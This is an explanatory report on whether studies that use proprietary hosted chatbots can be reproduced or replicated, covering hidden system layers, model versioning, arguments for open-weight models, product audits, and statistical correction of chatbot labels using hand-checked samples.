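# Can research done with proprietary chatbots be replicated?

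## What a hosted chatbot is, and what replicating a study with one would mean

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a program that uses a large language model to answer written messages. The model is a statistical system that has learned from very large amounts of text to estimate which word is likely to come next, and it builds an answer one word at a time. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers in psychology, political science, medicine and software engineering have used such programs to sort texts, stand in for survey respondents and talk with participants in experiments. Some study the chatbots themselves.

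A chatbot used in research usually belongs to a company. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, collected 85 software engineering papers with language-model experiments from two 2024 conferences, and 69 of them used OpenAI's models. The company runs the model on its own computers and can change the model, the hidden instructions around it or the terms of access at any time. This is a problem because researchers expect to be able to check a finding by repeating the work. What it would mean to repeat a study done with a hosted chatbot depends on what the chatbot consists of, and the model is only one part.

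### What lies between the question and the answer

When a researcher types a question into a chat window, the company's software first selects a model. In practice, a model is a file of weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how probable each possible next word is. A closed model is one whose owner keeps the weights private, so outsiders can use it only through the owner's servers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone with enough hardware can download and run, whether or not the training data are public. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on closed models, while Meta's Llama is open-weight.

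Companies issue dated versions of a model, called snapshots, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. The plain name gpt-4o is an alias, which the company can point to a newer snapshot. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists three snapshots that share that name. The names in a chat window are even less specific, and a company can change the model without changing its name. OpenAI's *Model release notes* record that GPT-5.2 Instant was updated on February 10, 2026, and kept the same name.

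Next the software assembles the text that the model will receive. It starts with the system prompt, a set of instructions that the vendor usually writes and does not show. Michaelov and colleagues think that the overwhelming majority of chat products have a hidden system prompt, and they name Claude as one of the few for which the vendor publishes any part of it. Then come the researcher's own standing instructions, if there are any, and material from uploaded files. If a file is long, the product may pass on only the passages that its search step picks out. Some products also add notes from earlier conversations (memory) and the results of a web search. The researcher's question comes last and is often the smallest part. The other parts also affect the output. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) point out in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language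 Models* that ChatGPT and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot use the same underlying models, yet their outputs differ substantially because Copilot automatically adds material from the user's project.

The software then turns the model's probabilities into words. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30%, the software picks "yes" at temperature 0, while at temperature 1 it draws at random in those proportions, so about three answers in ten will begin with "no". Safety filters may also block or replace text on the way in or out. They might act on interview excerpts about drug use or self-harm, for example, and the researcher may not learn that they did.

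All of this runs on a serving system, the hardware and software that answer requests. Identical requests can get different answers even at temperature 0, partly because servers process many users' requests together.

How much of this a researcher can see depends on how they access the model. They can use a hosted model through a chat window or through an API, the programming interface that lets software send requests to the model, or they can run an open-weight model on their own machine.

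| Layer | Chat window | API | Own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hidden | Hidden | A file on disk |
| Version | A product name; the vendor chooses what stands behind it | A snapshot or an alias, at the researcher's choice | An exact file, with a checksum to identify it |
| Vendor's system prompt | In force, usually hidden | The researcher writes the system prompt; any vendor additions are hidden | None, apart from readable defaults in the download |
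| Researcher's instructions and files | Visible to the person who wrote them | Part of the request, so easy to save | Part of the request, so easy to save |
| Memory | Sometimes on; its contents are only partly visible | Off unless the researcher's software adds it | Off unless the researcher's software adds it |
| Web search | Sometimes automatic | Usually an option in the request | None unless the researcher adds it |
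| Safety filters | Hidden | Hidden | Only those the researcher installs |
| Temperature | Rarely visible or adjustable | Adjustable on some models | Adjustable |
| Serving system | Hidden | Mostly hidden | The researcher's own |

An API is more open than a chat window, but it has limits. OpenAI's API can return a "fingerprint", a short code for the configuration of its servers. Baltes and colleagues note that a changed fingerprint reveals a change in configuration but doesn't let anyone restore the earlier one. According to Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, some leading models, including GPT-5, no longer let users set the temperature. With an open-weight model, a researcher can report the model's exact tag and checksum (a code computed from the file, which changes if the file does), and anyone with suitable hardware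 can start the same model with one command.

Michaelov and colleagues argue that if a closed system does well at arithmetic, an outsider cannot tell whether the language model, an attached calculator or a line in the system prompt is responsible. They call this the credit assignment problem and find no reliable way around it for closed systems. Strictly speaking, a paper on what "GPT-5" does reports how a whole product behaved on certain days.

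### Four roles in research

Sometimes the chatbot is the object of study. Bano and co-authors, cited by Baltes and colleagues, examined job candidate profiles that language models generated for software engineering posts. The profiles favoured men, lighter skin and slim builds, especially for senior roles. Such a claim is about the models, so the hidden layers are part of what is being studied.

The chatbot is probably more often a measuring tool. It labels texts, rates them or extracts facts from them, and the researcher then does statistics on the results. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research*, the researchers gave GPT-4o a human-written codebook and the transcript of a student focus group, and had it decide separately for each excerpt and each code whether the code applied. Cost explains much of the appeal. Baltes and colleagues quote one comparison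 in which labelling with GPT-4 took two days and cost about $122, while crowd workers took several weeks and cost $4,508.

A chatbot can also simulate a study participant. The researcher describes a person (age, sex, education, politics) and asks the model survey questions as if it were that person. Argyle and colleagues did this with GPT-3, using backgrounds from the American National Election Studies, a long-running voter survey, and called the results "silicon samples". *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that the model closely reproduced the political attitudes of groups.

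In the remaining role, the chatbot is an intervention. Real people talk to it, and the researcher measures how the conversation affects them. Feuerriegel and colleagues mention experiments in which chatbots persuade, teach or try to weaken belief in misinformation. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes how researchers can also give the chatbot a persona to steer a social encounter in ways that once required trained actors.

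### The interview study

The rest of this report uses an invented case as its example. In February 2026, a researcher has interviews, divided into 1,000 excerpts, in which nurses explain why they stayed in their jobs or left. She writes a codebook, a document that defines 12 labels ("workload", "conflict with managers" and so on) and gives a rule for applying each. She sets up a custom assistant in a chat product, with a page of instructions and the codebook as an uploaded file. She pastes in the excerpts twenty at a time and copies the answers into a spreadsheet. She reports that 38% of the excerpts mention workload, and that nurses who left mention it twice as often as nurses who stayed.

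Her assistant is a configured chatbot, meaning a hosted assistant that a researcher or vendor has set up with instructions, files, memory or tools on top of the model. OpenAI's version is the custom GPT. Cevik and Abu-Zidan (2025), in *Utilizing AI-Powered Thematic Analysis*, built one to find themes in students' comments on online medical courses. They first tried several public custom GPTs for qualitative analysis, but wrote their own because they could not inspect the instructions in the public ones. On comments from 220 students, their first attempt produced eight codes and their second produced 14, with five themes each time. They also had to keep typing extra prompts, so the instructions they published are not a full record of what the model received.

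*Examining Increased Ritalin and Adderall Use Among Low-Income People Who Use Drugs* (Aronson, Quiles and colleagues, 2026) closely resembles the invented case but uses another company's chatbot. The researchers uploaded their codebook to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, corrected its coding of a sample transcript over several rounds, and then had it code the remaining interviews one by one. They published their prompts. Two interviewers checked the coded transcripts line by line, coded four by hand, and found no significant discrepancies.

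Such an assistant can change without any action by its builder. On March 11, 2026, OpenAI stopped serving GPT-5.1 in ordinary chats and custom GPTs, but kept it available through the API. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* explains that when a model is retired in this way, custom GPTs switch automatically to a similar current one. If the nurse researcher had built her assistant on GPT-5.1, it would have been running on a different model by mid-March, even though her instructions and codebook had not changed. OpenAI is also retiring custom GPTs themselves. The standard retirement date is December 11, 2026, with a later date of February 28, 2027 for some workspaces, and OpenAI is steering creators towards a replacement called plugins.

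To repeat the interview study, a stranger would need:

- the 1,000 excerpts, in the same order and the same batches of twenty, and a note on whether each batch began a new conversation
- the instructions and the codebook, word for word
- every other message the researcher typed, corrections included
- the product, the model name on display, the dates, and whether memory, web search and other tools were on
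- the assistant's raw answers, including those from runs she threw away
- the rules by which she turned answers into spreadsheet rows, and the labels of any human who checked them
- the vendor's system prompt and filters as they stood on those days, and the method by which the product passed the codebook to the model
- access to the same snapshot on a comparable serving system

The researcher can supply everything down to the human labels, provided that she kept it and her interviewees agreed to share it. The vendor controls the last two items. The checklist by Feuerriegel and colleagues, which a panel of experts settled by vote, has 14 entries that cover most of what the researcher controls, including whether the sessions had persistent memory. Full conversation transcripts fell short of the required two-thirds majority, so the checklist includes them only as an optional extra.

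### Three ways to repeat it

An outside researcher needs only the saved answers to do a re-analysis, which means repeating the study's calculations on the chatbot's outputs. A re-analysis can check whether 38% of the rows are marked "workload" and whether the difference between leavers and stayers was calculated correctly. It doesn't require the chatbot, so it remains possible after the model is gone. It cannot show whether the chatbot would have given the same labels a second time.

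A re-run sends the original requests again to the original model in the original configuration. Once the vendor has replaced the model, sending the same requests to the assistant of the same name is no longer a re-run in this sense, however similar it looks on the screen. If the chatbot was an intervention that participants talked to, even an unchanged model would not be enough, because the participants' messages were replies to what the chatbot had just written. Repeating the study would require new conversations with new participants.

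Replication tests the same claim again with new data, a later model or a different model. For example, a researcher could interview other nurses, or give the same excerpts to another company's chatbot, and check whether the nurses who left still talk more about workload.

A chatbot can answer the same request differently each time, so researchers also need to settle what counts as a successful replication. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, propose running the task many times and comparing distributions of results, instead of expecting identical output as researchers did in the past. If ten original runs of the interview study had put the share for workload between 36% and 40%, a later set of runs centred on 38% would succeed even if hundreds of individual labels had changed, but a set centred on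 29% would fail.

The established terms fit these three kinds of repetition badly. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, calls a result reproduced when a different team gets it with the same experimental setup, which for computational work means the original authors' materials. It calls a result replicated when a different team gets it with a different setup and independently developed materials. ACM used the two words the other way round until 2020, when its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* announced a swap that brought its usage into line with other fields.

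In *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, Barba (2018) sorted publications from many disciplines and found that some treat "reproducibility" and "replicability" as synonyms, while others distinguish them in two opposing ways. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for work with the same data and code, and "replicability" for work with new data. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera nearly reverse this. For them, replicability means getting the same results from the same data, code and model, and reproducibility means getting similar findings when the same model is applied to new data. They use "robustness" for cases where the data stay the same but the models or prompts differ.

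If a second team sends the nurses' excerpts to another company's chatbot, that is a replication under ACM's scheme, because the measuring system is different, but not under the National Academies' definitions, because nobody has collected new data. Repeating a study on the original product is also hard to classify. Angermeir and colleagues, who re-ran published studies on commercial models, concluded that their own work met neither ACM definition, because the models had changed and the published materials were incomplete. They use "reproduction" and "replication" interchangeably, as do Baltes and colleagues, who follow them.

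Part of this disagreement is only about vocabulary, but part is about whether a chatbot's answers are data or a step in the calculation. If they are data, then saving them and sharing the analysis meets the usual standard, as it does for surveys, where nobody can interview the same respondents twice in the same state. If the chatbot is part of the calculation, like a statistics program, then someone who cannot run it cannot check the work.

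Whether a closed model is acceptable also depends on the kind of claim. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models when a single output is enough to establish the claim, such as when the claim is only that some system can do a task, or when anyone can verify the solution it produced. They accept closed models for measuring performance only in principle, provided the vendor keeps versions fixed and available, and reject them for research on a model's inner mechanisms. The interview study falls between these cases because its claim is about nurses and the chatbot was only the instrument. Must other researchers be able to re-run the chatbot before the finding counts, or is it enough that they can re-analyze the saved answers and that the claim holds when the study is repeated with a different model?

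## The case for keeping closed models out of research by default

Some researchers hold that a scientific claim should not rest on a model that other people cannot run. They want open-weight models to be the default and expect anyone who uses a closed model to explain why. Most do not call for a ban on closed models.

### How the position developed

Five months after ChatGPT's release, the political scientist Arthur Spirling (2023) pointed out in *Open generative AI models are a way forward for science* that a team trying to replicate a study could not know whether the model would have the same training data, or whether anyone would still support the technology. According to ChemistryViews' *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement*, he wanted researchers to build open models together. The company Hugging Face had already built one such model, BLOOM, with more than 1,000 volunteer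 researchers and some French government money.

At about the same time, Anna Rogers, who works on language processing, proposed a narrower rule for peer review. She argued that authors should not have to use a baseline, an existing system they compare their own with, unless it is open and reasonably reproducible. Willison quotes the rule in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review in computational linguistics, now tells reviewers not to ask for closed models as baselines. In March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues knew of no other research venue with a policy on closed models.

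Palmer, Smith and Spirling (2024) extended the demand to academic research in general in *Using Proprietary Language Models in Academic Research Requires Explicit Justification*. Under their rule, researchers may use closed models but must justify the choice. Baltes and colleagues apply much the same rule to software engineering. If a language model is central to a study, they expect reviewers to check that the study also used an open model or argued convincingly that doing so was impractical.

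In psychology, *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving priority to open models and standardising how authors report model use. One of its four authors, the Princeton psychologist M. J. Crockett, gives fuller reasons in the essay *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists* (2026): OpenAI has not disclosed its training data, outputs shift as engineers adjust the models to suit the company, and its executives have different goals from scientists.

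Hidden training data can mislead psychology researchers. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* (2026) deals with experiments that use a model to estimate how much of people's performance on a language task the statistics of text alone could explain. If the test items were in the training data, the model scores too well, and the researchers may wrongly conclude that people need nothing beyond those statistics. Outsiders can't easily rule out that a closed model was trained on the test items.

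### Three problems

Michaelov and colleagues present the most developed version of the case. They focus on studies whose conclusions about models are meant to hold beyond the day of the test.

A study that uses a closed model assumes that the model's past outputs are informative about whatever has the same name today. This assumption can fail, which has been called the versioning problem. OpenAI does not always update ChatGPT for everyone at once, and in the past it did not always announce updates. Even a small change in training, such as adding more text from similar sources, can abruptly alter a model's internal states and its performance. The vendor can also change a filter or the search step without changing the model. When the vendor withdraws a model, research on it "expires along with these models", as has happened with the original GPT-3.

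To solve the versioning problem, a vendor would have to do all of the following:

- let users specify the exact version they want
- keep earlier versions available long enough for most comparisons to remain possible
- give outsiders good reason to trust both promises

Michaelov and colleagues know of no vendor that guarantees this. They add in their checklist for authors that fixing the weights would not be enough, because the guarantee has to cover the complete system, including filters and the method for choosing words. A dated snapshot goes some way towards fixing the weights, but the date doesn't show whether the filters have changed. For now they advise authors to report the approximate version and the date of use, mainly so that readers know when they should definitely not assume the same behaviour.

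Closed chatbots are also hard to compare because of the credit assignment problem, which is the difficulty of knowing which part of a product is responsible for a result. Language models are very sensitive to small changes in their prompts, so if one company's chatbot gives more cautious medical advice than another's, the reason could be a single sentence in a hidden system prompt. A vendor could solve this by hosting the bare model, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3, or by letting customers configure everything around it.

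Michaelov and colleagues call the remaining obstacle the information restriction problem. A closed model usually returns only text, but many tests need the probabilities the model assigns to possible words. One of their examples is a story about a camper who has forgotten her pillow and stuffs an old sweater with something instead. "Leaves" is an unlikely but workable ending, while "water" is impossible. Suppose the model gives "clothes" 60%, "leaves" 2% and "water" almost nothing. A researcher with those numbers could see that the model separates the possible from the impossible, but one who sees only the most likely ending, "clothes", can't tell how it rates the other two.

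A researcher who can't look up the probabilities a chatbot assigns to possible endings of a sentence could ask it which ending makes sense. But that measures its ability to answer questions about sentences, and earlier work suggests that this favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models, which have had more training for particular tasks. Closed models are often of this kind, so they may look better than they are. Asking a chatbot how confident it is in a diagnosis does not help either, because the percentage it writes may not reflect the probability it computed. Some vendors return probabilities for the words their model produced. But Michaelov and colleagues have found no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, another early model, that lets researchers look up the probabilities of words they choose, and none that gives access to its internal states.

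### Which claims a closed model can support

Michaelov and colleagues weigh these problems against six kinds of research goal. The verdicts below are theirs, and most of the examples are invented.

| Goal | Example | Is a closed model enough? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | A chatbot passed a certain exam | Yes | One success establishes the claim, whichever part of the product produced it |
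| Verifiable solution | A chatbot suggests a mathematical proof | Yes | Others can check the proof without the chatbot |
| Model evaluation | A chatbot labels interview excerpts with 85% accuracy | Only in principle | The version that earned the score may change or disappear |
| Model comparison | One chatbot labels excerpts better than another | Only in principle | Versions may change, and hidden prompts, filters or tools may explain the gap |
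| Behavioural interpretability: explaining a model from its outputs | A new training method made a model better at reasoning | Only in principle | Both of those difficulties apply, and text alone is often too little evidence |
| Mechanistic interpretability: explaining a model from its internal states | Certain parts of the network handle negation | No | The vendor does not give access to the internal states |

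An open-weight model is enough for every goal except the last, for which researchers may also need the training data or code. The verdict "only in principle" is strict because vendors do not meet the conditions, so in practice Michaelov and colleagues consider today's closed models unsuitable for most evaluation, comparison and interpretability. They advise researchers to use an open-weight model whenever they can, and otherwise to document the risks and how they addressed them. They would let reviewers reject a paper that does neither.

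They also answer the objection that open-weight models take money and skill to run. They reply that companies now host such models cheaply, and that public projects in the United States and Europe give researchers free access to the models' internal states.

The other objection is that the best models may be closed. They reply that outsiders cannot verify the comparisons, so reported performance alone is not a good reason to choose a closed model. That reply seems weaker when researchers run their own test. If the nurse researcher labels 200 excerpts by hand, and a closed model agrees with her clearly more often than an open-weight one, she has a reason to choose it that doesn't depend on published scores. Her result covers only her own excerpts and the days she ran the test, but that may be all she needs.

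### What depends on the vendor, and what does not

In *Open 'AI' models are the future*, the linguist Will Styler argues that only open models have a future in real scientific work. Through an API, he cannot confirm that today's model is the same as yesterday's, experiment on it in meaningful ways, or compare it with another model while keeping everything else identical. He also doesn't know what happens between the prompt and the generated text. These problems all come from the vendor's control over the model, and the vendor could fix most of them. It could publish its system prompts and describe its filters. It could also return full probabilities, as OpenAI once did with GPT-3. There may be commercial or safety reasons not to, but these changes are technically possible.

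Even a company that announced every update in detail could still switch off the model that a study used. This risk is not unique to chatbots. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, advise social scientists to "start open", partly because companies such as OpenAI do not have scientific aims, but they concede in a footnote that the same could be said of most proprietary software. Unlike a hosted chatbot, however, an installed statistics program normally stays on the researcher's computer until she replaces it.

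*How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) presents the views of four groups of scientists. While revising one of their own papers, the group around Eric Schulz found that they could no longer reproduce their first results, probably because the provider had changed something. They call open models the obvious solution. They also compare language models to knowledgeable research assistants who make mistakes. This comparison weakens the demand for exact re-runs, because studies still count even if they relied on an assistant who has since left the university and can't repeat the work. But a model is a file that someone could keep, so scientists can reasonably object to a decision not to keep it.

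Other difficulties would remain even if every vendor opened its models. Differences in hardware and software can change the output of any AI system, as Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge. Closed models make this problem worse because their users cannot report what hardware and software produced the output.

A larger difficulty is that nobody fully understands how a large language model arrives at an answer, even with access to its weights. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) discusses simulations in which language models play the members of a society. Such a simulation may reproduce a real-life pattern for reasons unrelated to its actual causes, so the match does not explain the pattern. This applies to open-weight models such as Llama as much as to closed ones such as GPT. Emily Bender and two co-authors, another of the four groups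 in the article by Binz and colleagues, object to large language models in general on similar grounds and prefer small tools built for one task. A researcher who rejects closed models because their reasoning is obscure would have to reject most open-weight models too.

Understanding the mechanism isn't always necessary, though. Zhao and colleagues point out that a barometer helps predict the weather without causing it. They accept predictions from a model whose workings are unclear as long as someone can check them against observed outcomes. Researchers can check a chatbot's labels for interviews against labels made by people, but they can't check its simulation of how voters would react to an untried policy, even if the model's weights are open.

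### When the product is the object of study

Credit assignment matters much less if the researcher wants to know about the product. Millions of people ask ChatGPT for advice, and testing a bare model would miss part of what they receive. Michaelov and colleagues likewise say that researchers studying AI's effects on people should generally use the systems people actually use, and should justify the choice explicitly. The same goes for research on harm, where a single documented pattern can matter immediately. They compare such research to earlier work on gender bias in Google Translate.

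The problem returns when authors claim more than the product can show. "In May 2026 this chatbot described engineers as men more often than as women" is a claim about a product, but "Language models learn this bias from their training data" requires ruling out the system prompt, which an outsider cannot do. Version changes are at least as serious a problem for products as for models, because the vendor can change any layer. If a chatbot draws on memories of past conversations, two users may not even have the same product on the same day. A study of a chatbot therefore needs a date and a description of the accounts it used, and its findings may go out of date quickly.

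The interview study, with its claim about nurses, is a harder case. If the researcher reads all 1,000 excerpts and corrects the labels, the chatbot has only made suggestions, and the study resembles the verifiable solutions in the table. If she instead checks 100 excerpts chosen at random, finds 90 labelled correctly, and trusts the rest, she relies on the chatbot's performance during a few days in February 2026. Her estimate of its accuracy in February is still valid if OpenAI replaces the model in March. But if she recommends her assistant to other researchers as a method that is right 90% of the time, she needs the guarantees that no vendor gives.

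## The case for using closed models under conditions

Researchers who defend closed models in science accept that a vendor can change or withdraw one without warning, but they argue that this doesn't ruin every study that used one. In their view, the effect on a study depends on what others need to check its finding, and some findings can be checked without the chatbot.

### Results that others can check without the chatbot

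On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer usually does the checking because there are so many steps.

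The communities around the Lean language and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that Mathlib states the hypothesis correctly, that Alpöge's code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof.

None of these steps involves Claude. The proof's validity does not depend on the model's version, system prompt or temperature, and the theorem would stand if Anthropic withdrew Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and a second checker went through the 1,484,729 declarations behind the theorems without finding an error. Rubinstein published the scripts so that anyone can repeat the work.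 On November 25, a group at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, which also passed Rubinstein's checks.

Even Michaelov and colleagues accept using closed models to produce solutions that others can verify. Ordinary research also produces outputs that others can verify. For example, if a chatbot writes the script that calculates a study's averages, a colleague can read the script and run it without the chatbot.

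The objection is that a check covers only what somebody wrote down to be checked. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives the example of two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the statement in the code is false (0³ + 0³ = 0³). A reader who knows Lean would spot the mistake, but some statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Around 38 of the papers with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

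The checkers can have faults too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in 2026 of newly found bugs in Lean's own checker and others, as AI models became good at finding them. Breitner responded by writing a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness, and the community used it on the Riemann proof. That proof passed every test, so the objection doesn't undermine it. But the argument doesn't extend to all research, because no program can certify that a nurse's remark about "never getting a break" belongs under "workload".

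### Studies of the product itself

A researcher who wants to know what advice patients, students or voters get from a chatbot has to test the product those people use. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) audited how far research on language processing depends on commercial models, and the result worries them. They still call the use of frontier models, the most capable available, "a legitimate, often necessary, scientific practice". They argue that when a paper examines a newly released system, that system is the object of study and has no substitute.

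In one such study, *Patient Facing AI Chatbots in Digital Orthodontic Education*, Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan (2026) wrote 40 questions in Turkish about eating and drinking with braces or clear aligners. On May 1, 2026, they put each question to the free and paid versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, opening a new chat every time and keeping the first answer. Two dentists then rated the 160 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. One rating, from 0 to 100, measured how well a patient could act on the advice. Paid ChatGPT averaged 99.6, free ChatGPT 77.9, free Gemini 71.3 and paid Gemini 65.8. The dentists judged six answers potentially harmful, three from free ChatGPT, two from free Gemini and one from paid Gemini.

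Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan call their result a "time-specific benchmark" and warn against reading it as a permanent ranking. Such a result is still useful. It gives dentists a reason to ask patients what a chatbot has told them. Another team can also ask the same products the same 40 questions a year later, and any large difference would show how the advice has changed. Economists similarly use price surveys without being expected to collect the same month's prices again.

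It is less clear what the study observed. Companies can send users of one product to different models, and Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan did not know which models had answered them, so they reported only the names of the subscriptions. They also asked each question only once per product. The difference between three harmful answers out of 40 and none could easily be chance, and they treat those counts as descriptive. They recorded only what one set of accounts in Türkiye received on one day. To describe what patients in general were told that spring, they would have needed more accounts and several answers to each question.

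### The comparison with human participants

Nobody can re-run a survey from 2016 either. Researchers who doubt the result draw a new sample and see whether the claim still holds.

*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) applies this standard to both human samples and samples simulated by a language model, defining a study as replicated if the new sample leads to the same conclusion as the original. To find out which studies deserve another replication with people, the researchers took 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated earlier studies with human participants, and compared the conclusions from simulated participants with those from real ones. In *Arti-“fickle” Intelligence*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise advise political and social scientists to focus on what they can infer about real people, and to validate the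 model's output for that purpose.

Dong and colleagues likewise audit only whether others can run the original experiment again, not whether its claims could be shown false. Once a vendor retires the model, the interview study can no longer be re-run, but it can still be replicated.

The comparison no longer holds when a replication fails. Two random samples of people from the same population differ by chance, and researchers can use statistics to estimate roughly how much difference to expect. They have no comparable way to estimate the effect of changing models. Cummins (2025) built simulated samples in 252 configurations and compared them with human data on the ranking of participants, the spread of answers and the correlations between questionnaires. A very small number of choices changed the match dramatically. If a study of simulated voters fails to replicate with a newer model, the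 original claim may be wrong, or the newer model may be a poor stand-in for voters. Researchers cannot tell which without asking real voters.

The interview study is in a better position, because its nurses are real and a person can check any label.

### Correcting the chatbot's mistakes

Scientists often use instruments that make mistakes, provided that they can estimate the mistakes and allow for them. In 2023 two groups of statisticians and social scientists worked out how to do this for labels from any machine-learning system. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, call their method by the name in the title. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call theirs design-based supervised learning. For a simple average, both rest on the same idea, which survey statisticians already knew as the difference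 estimator:

**estimate = the model's average over all texts − the average of (model label − human label) in a random hand-checked sample**

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 texts and wants to know what share of them is positive in tone. A hosted model labels all of them and marks 42% as positive. She then draws 500 texts at random and labels them herself, with this result:

| | She says positive | She says not positive | Total |
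|---|---|---|---|
| Model says positive | 170 | 40 | 210 |
| Model says not positive | 10 | 280 | 290 |
| Total | 180 | 320 | 500 |

The 40 false positives are 8% of the checked texts, and the 10 false negatives are 2%. The model's estimate of the share is therefore 8 − 2 = 6 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 42 − 6 = 36%.

She also needs to know how much this figure could vary with the random choice of the 500 texts. Each checked text contributes +1 if it is a false positive, −1 if it is a false negative and 0 if the two labels agree. The variance of these values is 0.08 + 0.02 − 0.06² = 0.0964. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 39%. If the 10,000 texts are themselves a sample from a larger population, the formula from Angelopoulos and colleagues adds a second,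 smaller term, which raises the standard error to about 1.5 points.

Without the correction, she would have reported 42% with a standard error of half a point, a precise but wrong estimate. The model in this example is right 90% of the time, which is not accurate enough to skip the correction. Egami and colleagues simulated a regression using labels with 90% accuracy and found that the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

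Her 500 hand labels alone would also have given 36%, but with a standard error of 2.1 points. The model's labels help because a random sample can contain a few too many positive texts by chance, and she can detect this from the model's labels on all 10,000 texts. To get a standard error of 1.4 points without the model, she would have had to read about 1,200 texts.

Egami and colleagues' method reaches the same answer by adjusting each label. The researcher checked 500 of 10,000 texts, so each text had a 0.05 probability of selection, and each mistake she found stands for 20 in the full set. The chatbot labelled 4,200 texts positive. Subtracting 20 × 40 for the false positives she found and adding 20 × 10 for the positives it missed gives 3,600, or 36%. In the full method, a statistical model combines the chatbot's labels with other information about the texts before the adjustment. The adjusted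 labels can then be used in a regression.

The texts needn't all have the same probability of being checked. A researcher could check one in ten of the texts that the model marked positive and one in fifty of the others, and weight the mistakes accordingly. But she has to know each text's probability, and none may be zero, because if she checked only the positives, she would miss every false negative.

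Egami and colleagues tested this correction on 18 datasets. In one, a language model classified texts by whether they contained misinformation, with 78% accuracy. The uncorrected estimate of the share containing misinformation was off by 9 percentage points, and its confidence intervals almost never contained the true value. With 100 hand labels, the corrected estimate had almost no bias, and its intervals contained the true value 96% of the time.

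### What happens when the model is gone

Researchers can recompute the corrected estimate after the vendor retires the model, because the formula uses only saved labels, 10,000 from the model and 500 from a person. For one of their tests, Egami and colleagues used labels that GPT-3 had given to congressional bills, and OpenAI's withdrawal of the original GPT-3 doesn't affect the result. The method would still be valid even if the vendor silently updated the model halfway through the 10,000 texts. The later labels might be worse, but a random sample of the whole set would contain the additional mistakes in proportion.

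The estimate depends on how the researcher chose and used the checked texts. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the model's predictions are independent of the hand-labelled data. If the nurse researcher rewrites her instructions until the chatbot agrees with her on certain excerpts, and then measures its mistakes on those same excerpts, she will undercount them. She needs one set of excerpts for improving the instructions and a fresh random set for the correction.

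She also needs to check enough excerpts in each group she compares. Suppose half of her 1,000 excerpts come from nurses who left, and the chatbot marks "workload" in 51% of theirs and 25% of the stayers'. She checks 50 from each group and finds eight false positives and two false negatives. If these mistakes fell evenly across the two groups, the gap would remain. But if the chatbot tends to mark "workload" wrongly when a nurse has quit, all eight false positives could be among the leavers and both false negatives among the stayers. The corrected shares would then be 35% and 29%, and the difference of 6 points would have a standard error of about 6. The data would no longer support her main finding, even though the chatbot marked 90% of the checked excerpts correctly.

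A poor model can also make the estimate less precise than one based on the hand labels alone. In the example above, a model that mislabeled about 30% of the texts, with equal numbers of false positives and false negatives, would raise the standard error to 2.4 points, from 2.1 with only the hand labels. *PPI++* (2023), a refinement of prediction-powered inference, addresses this problem by giving the model's labels less weight when they are poor.

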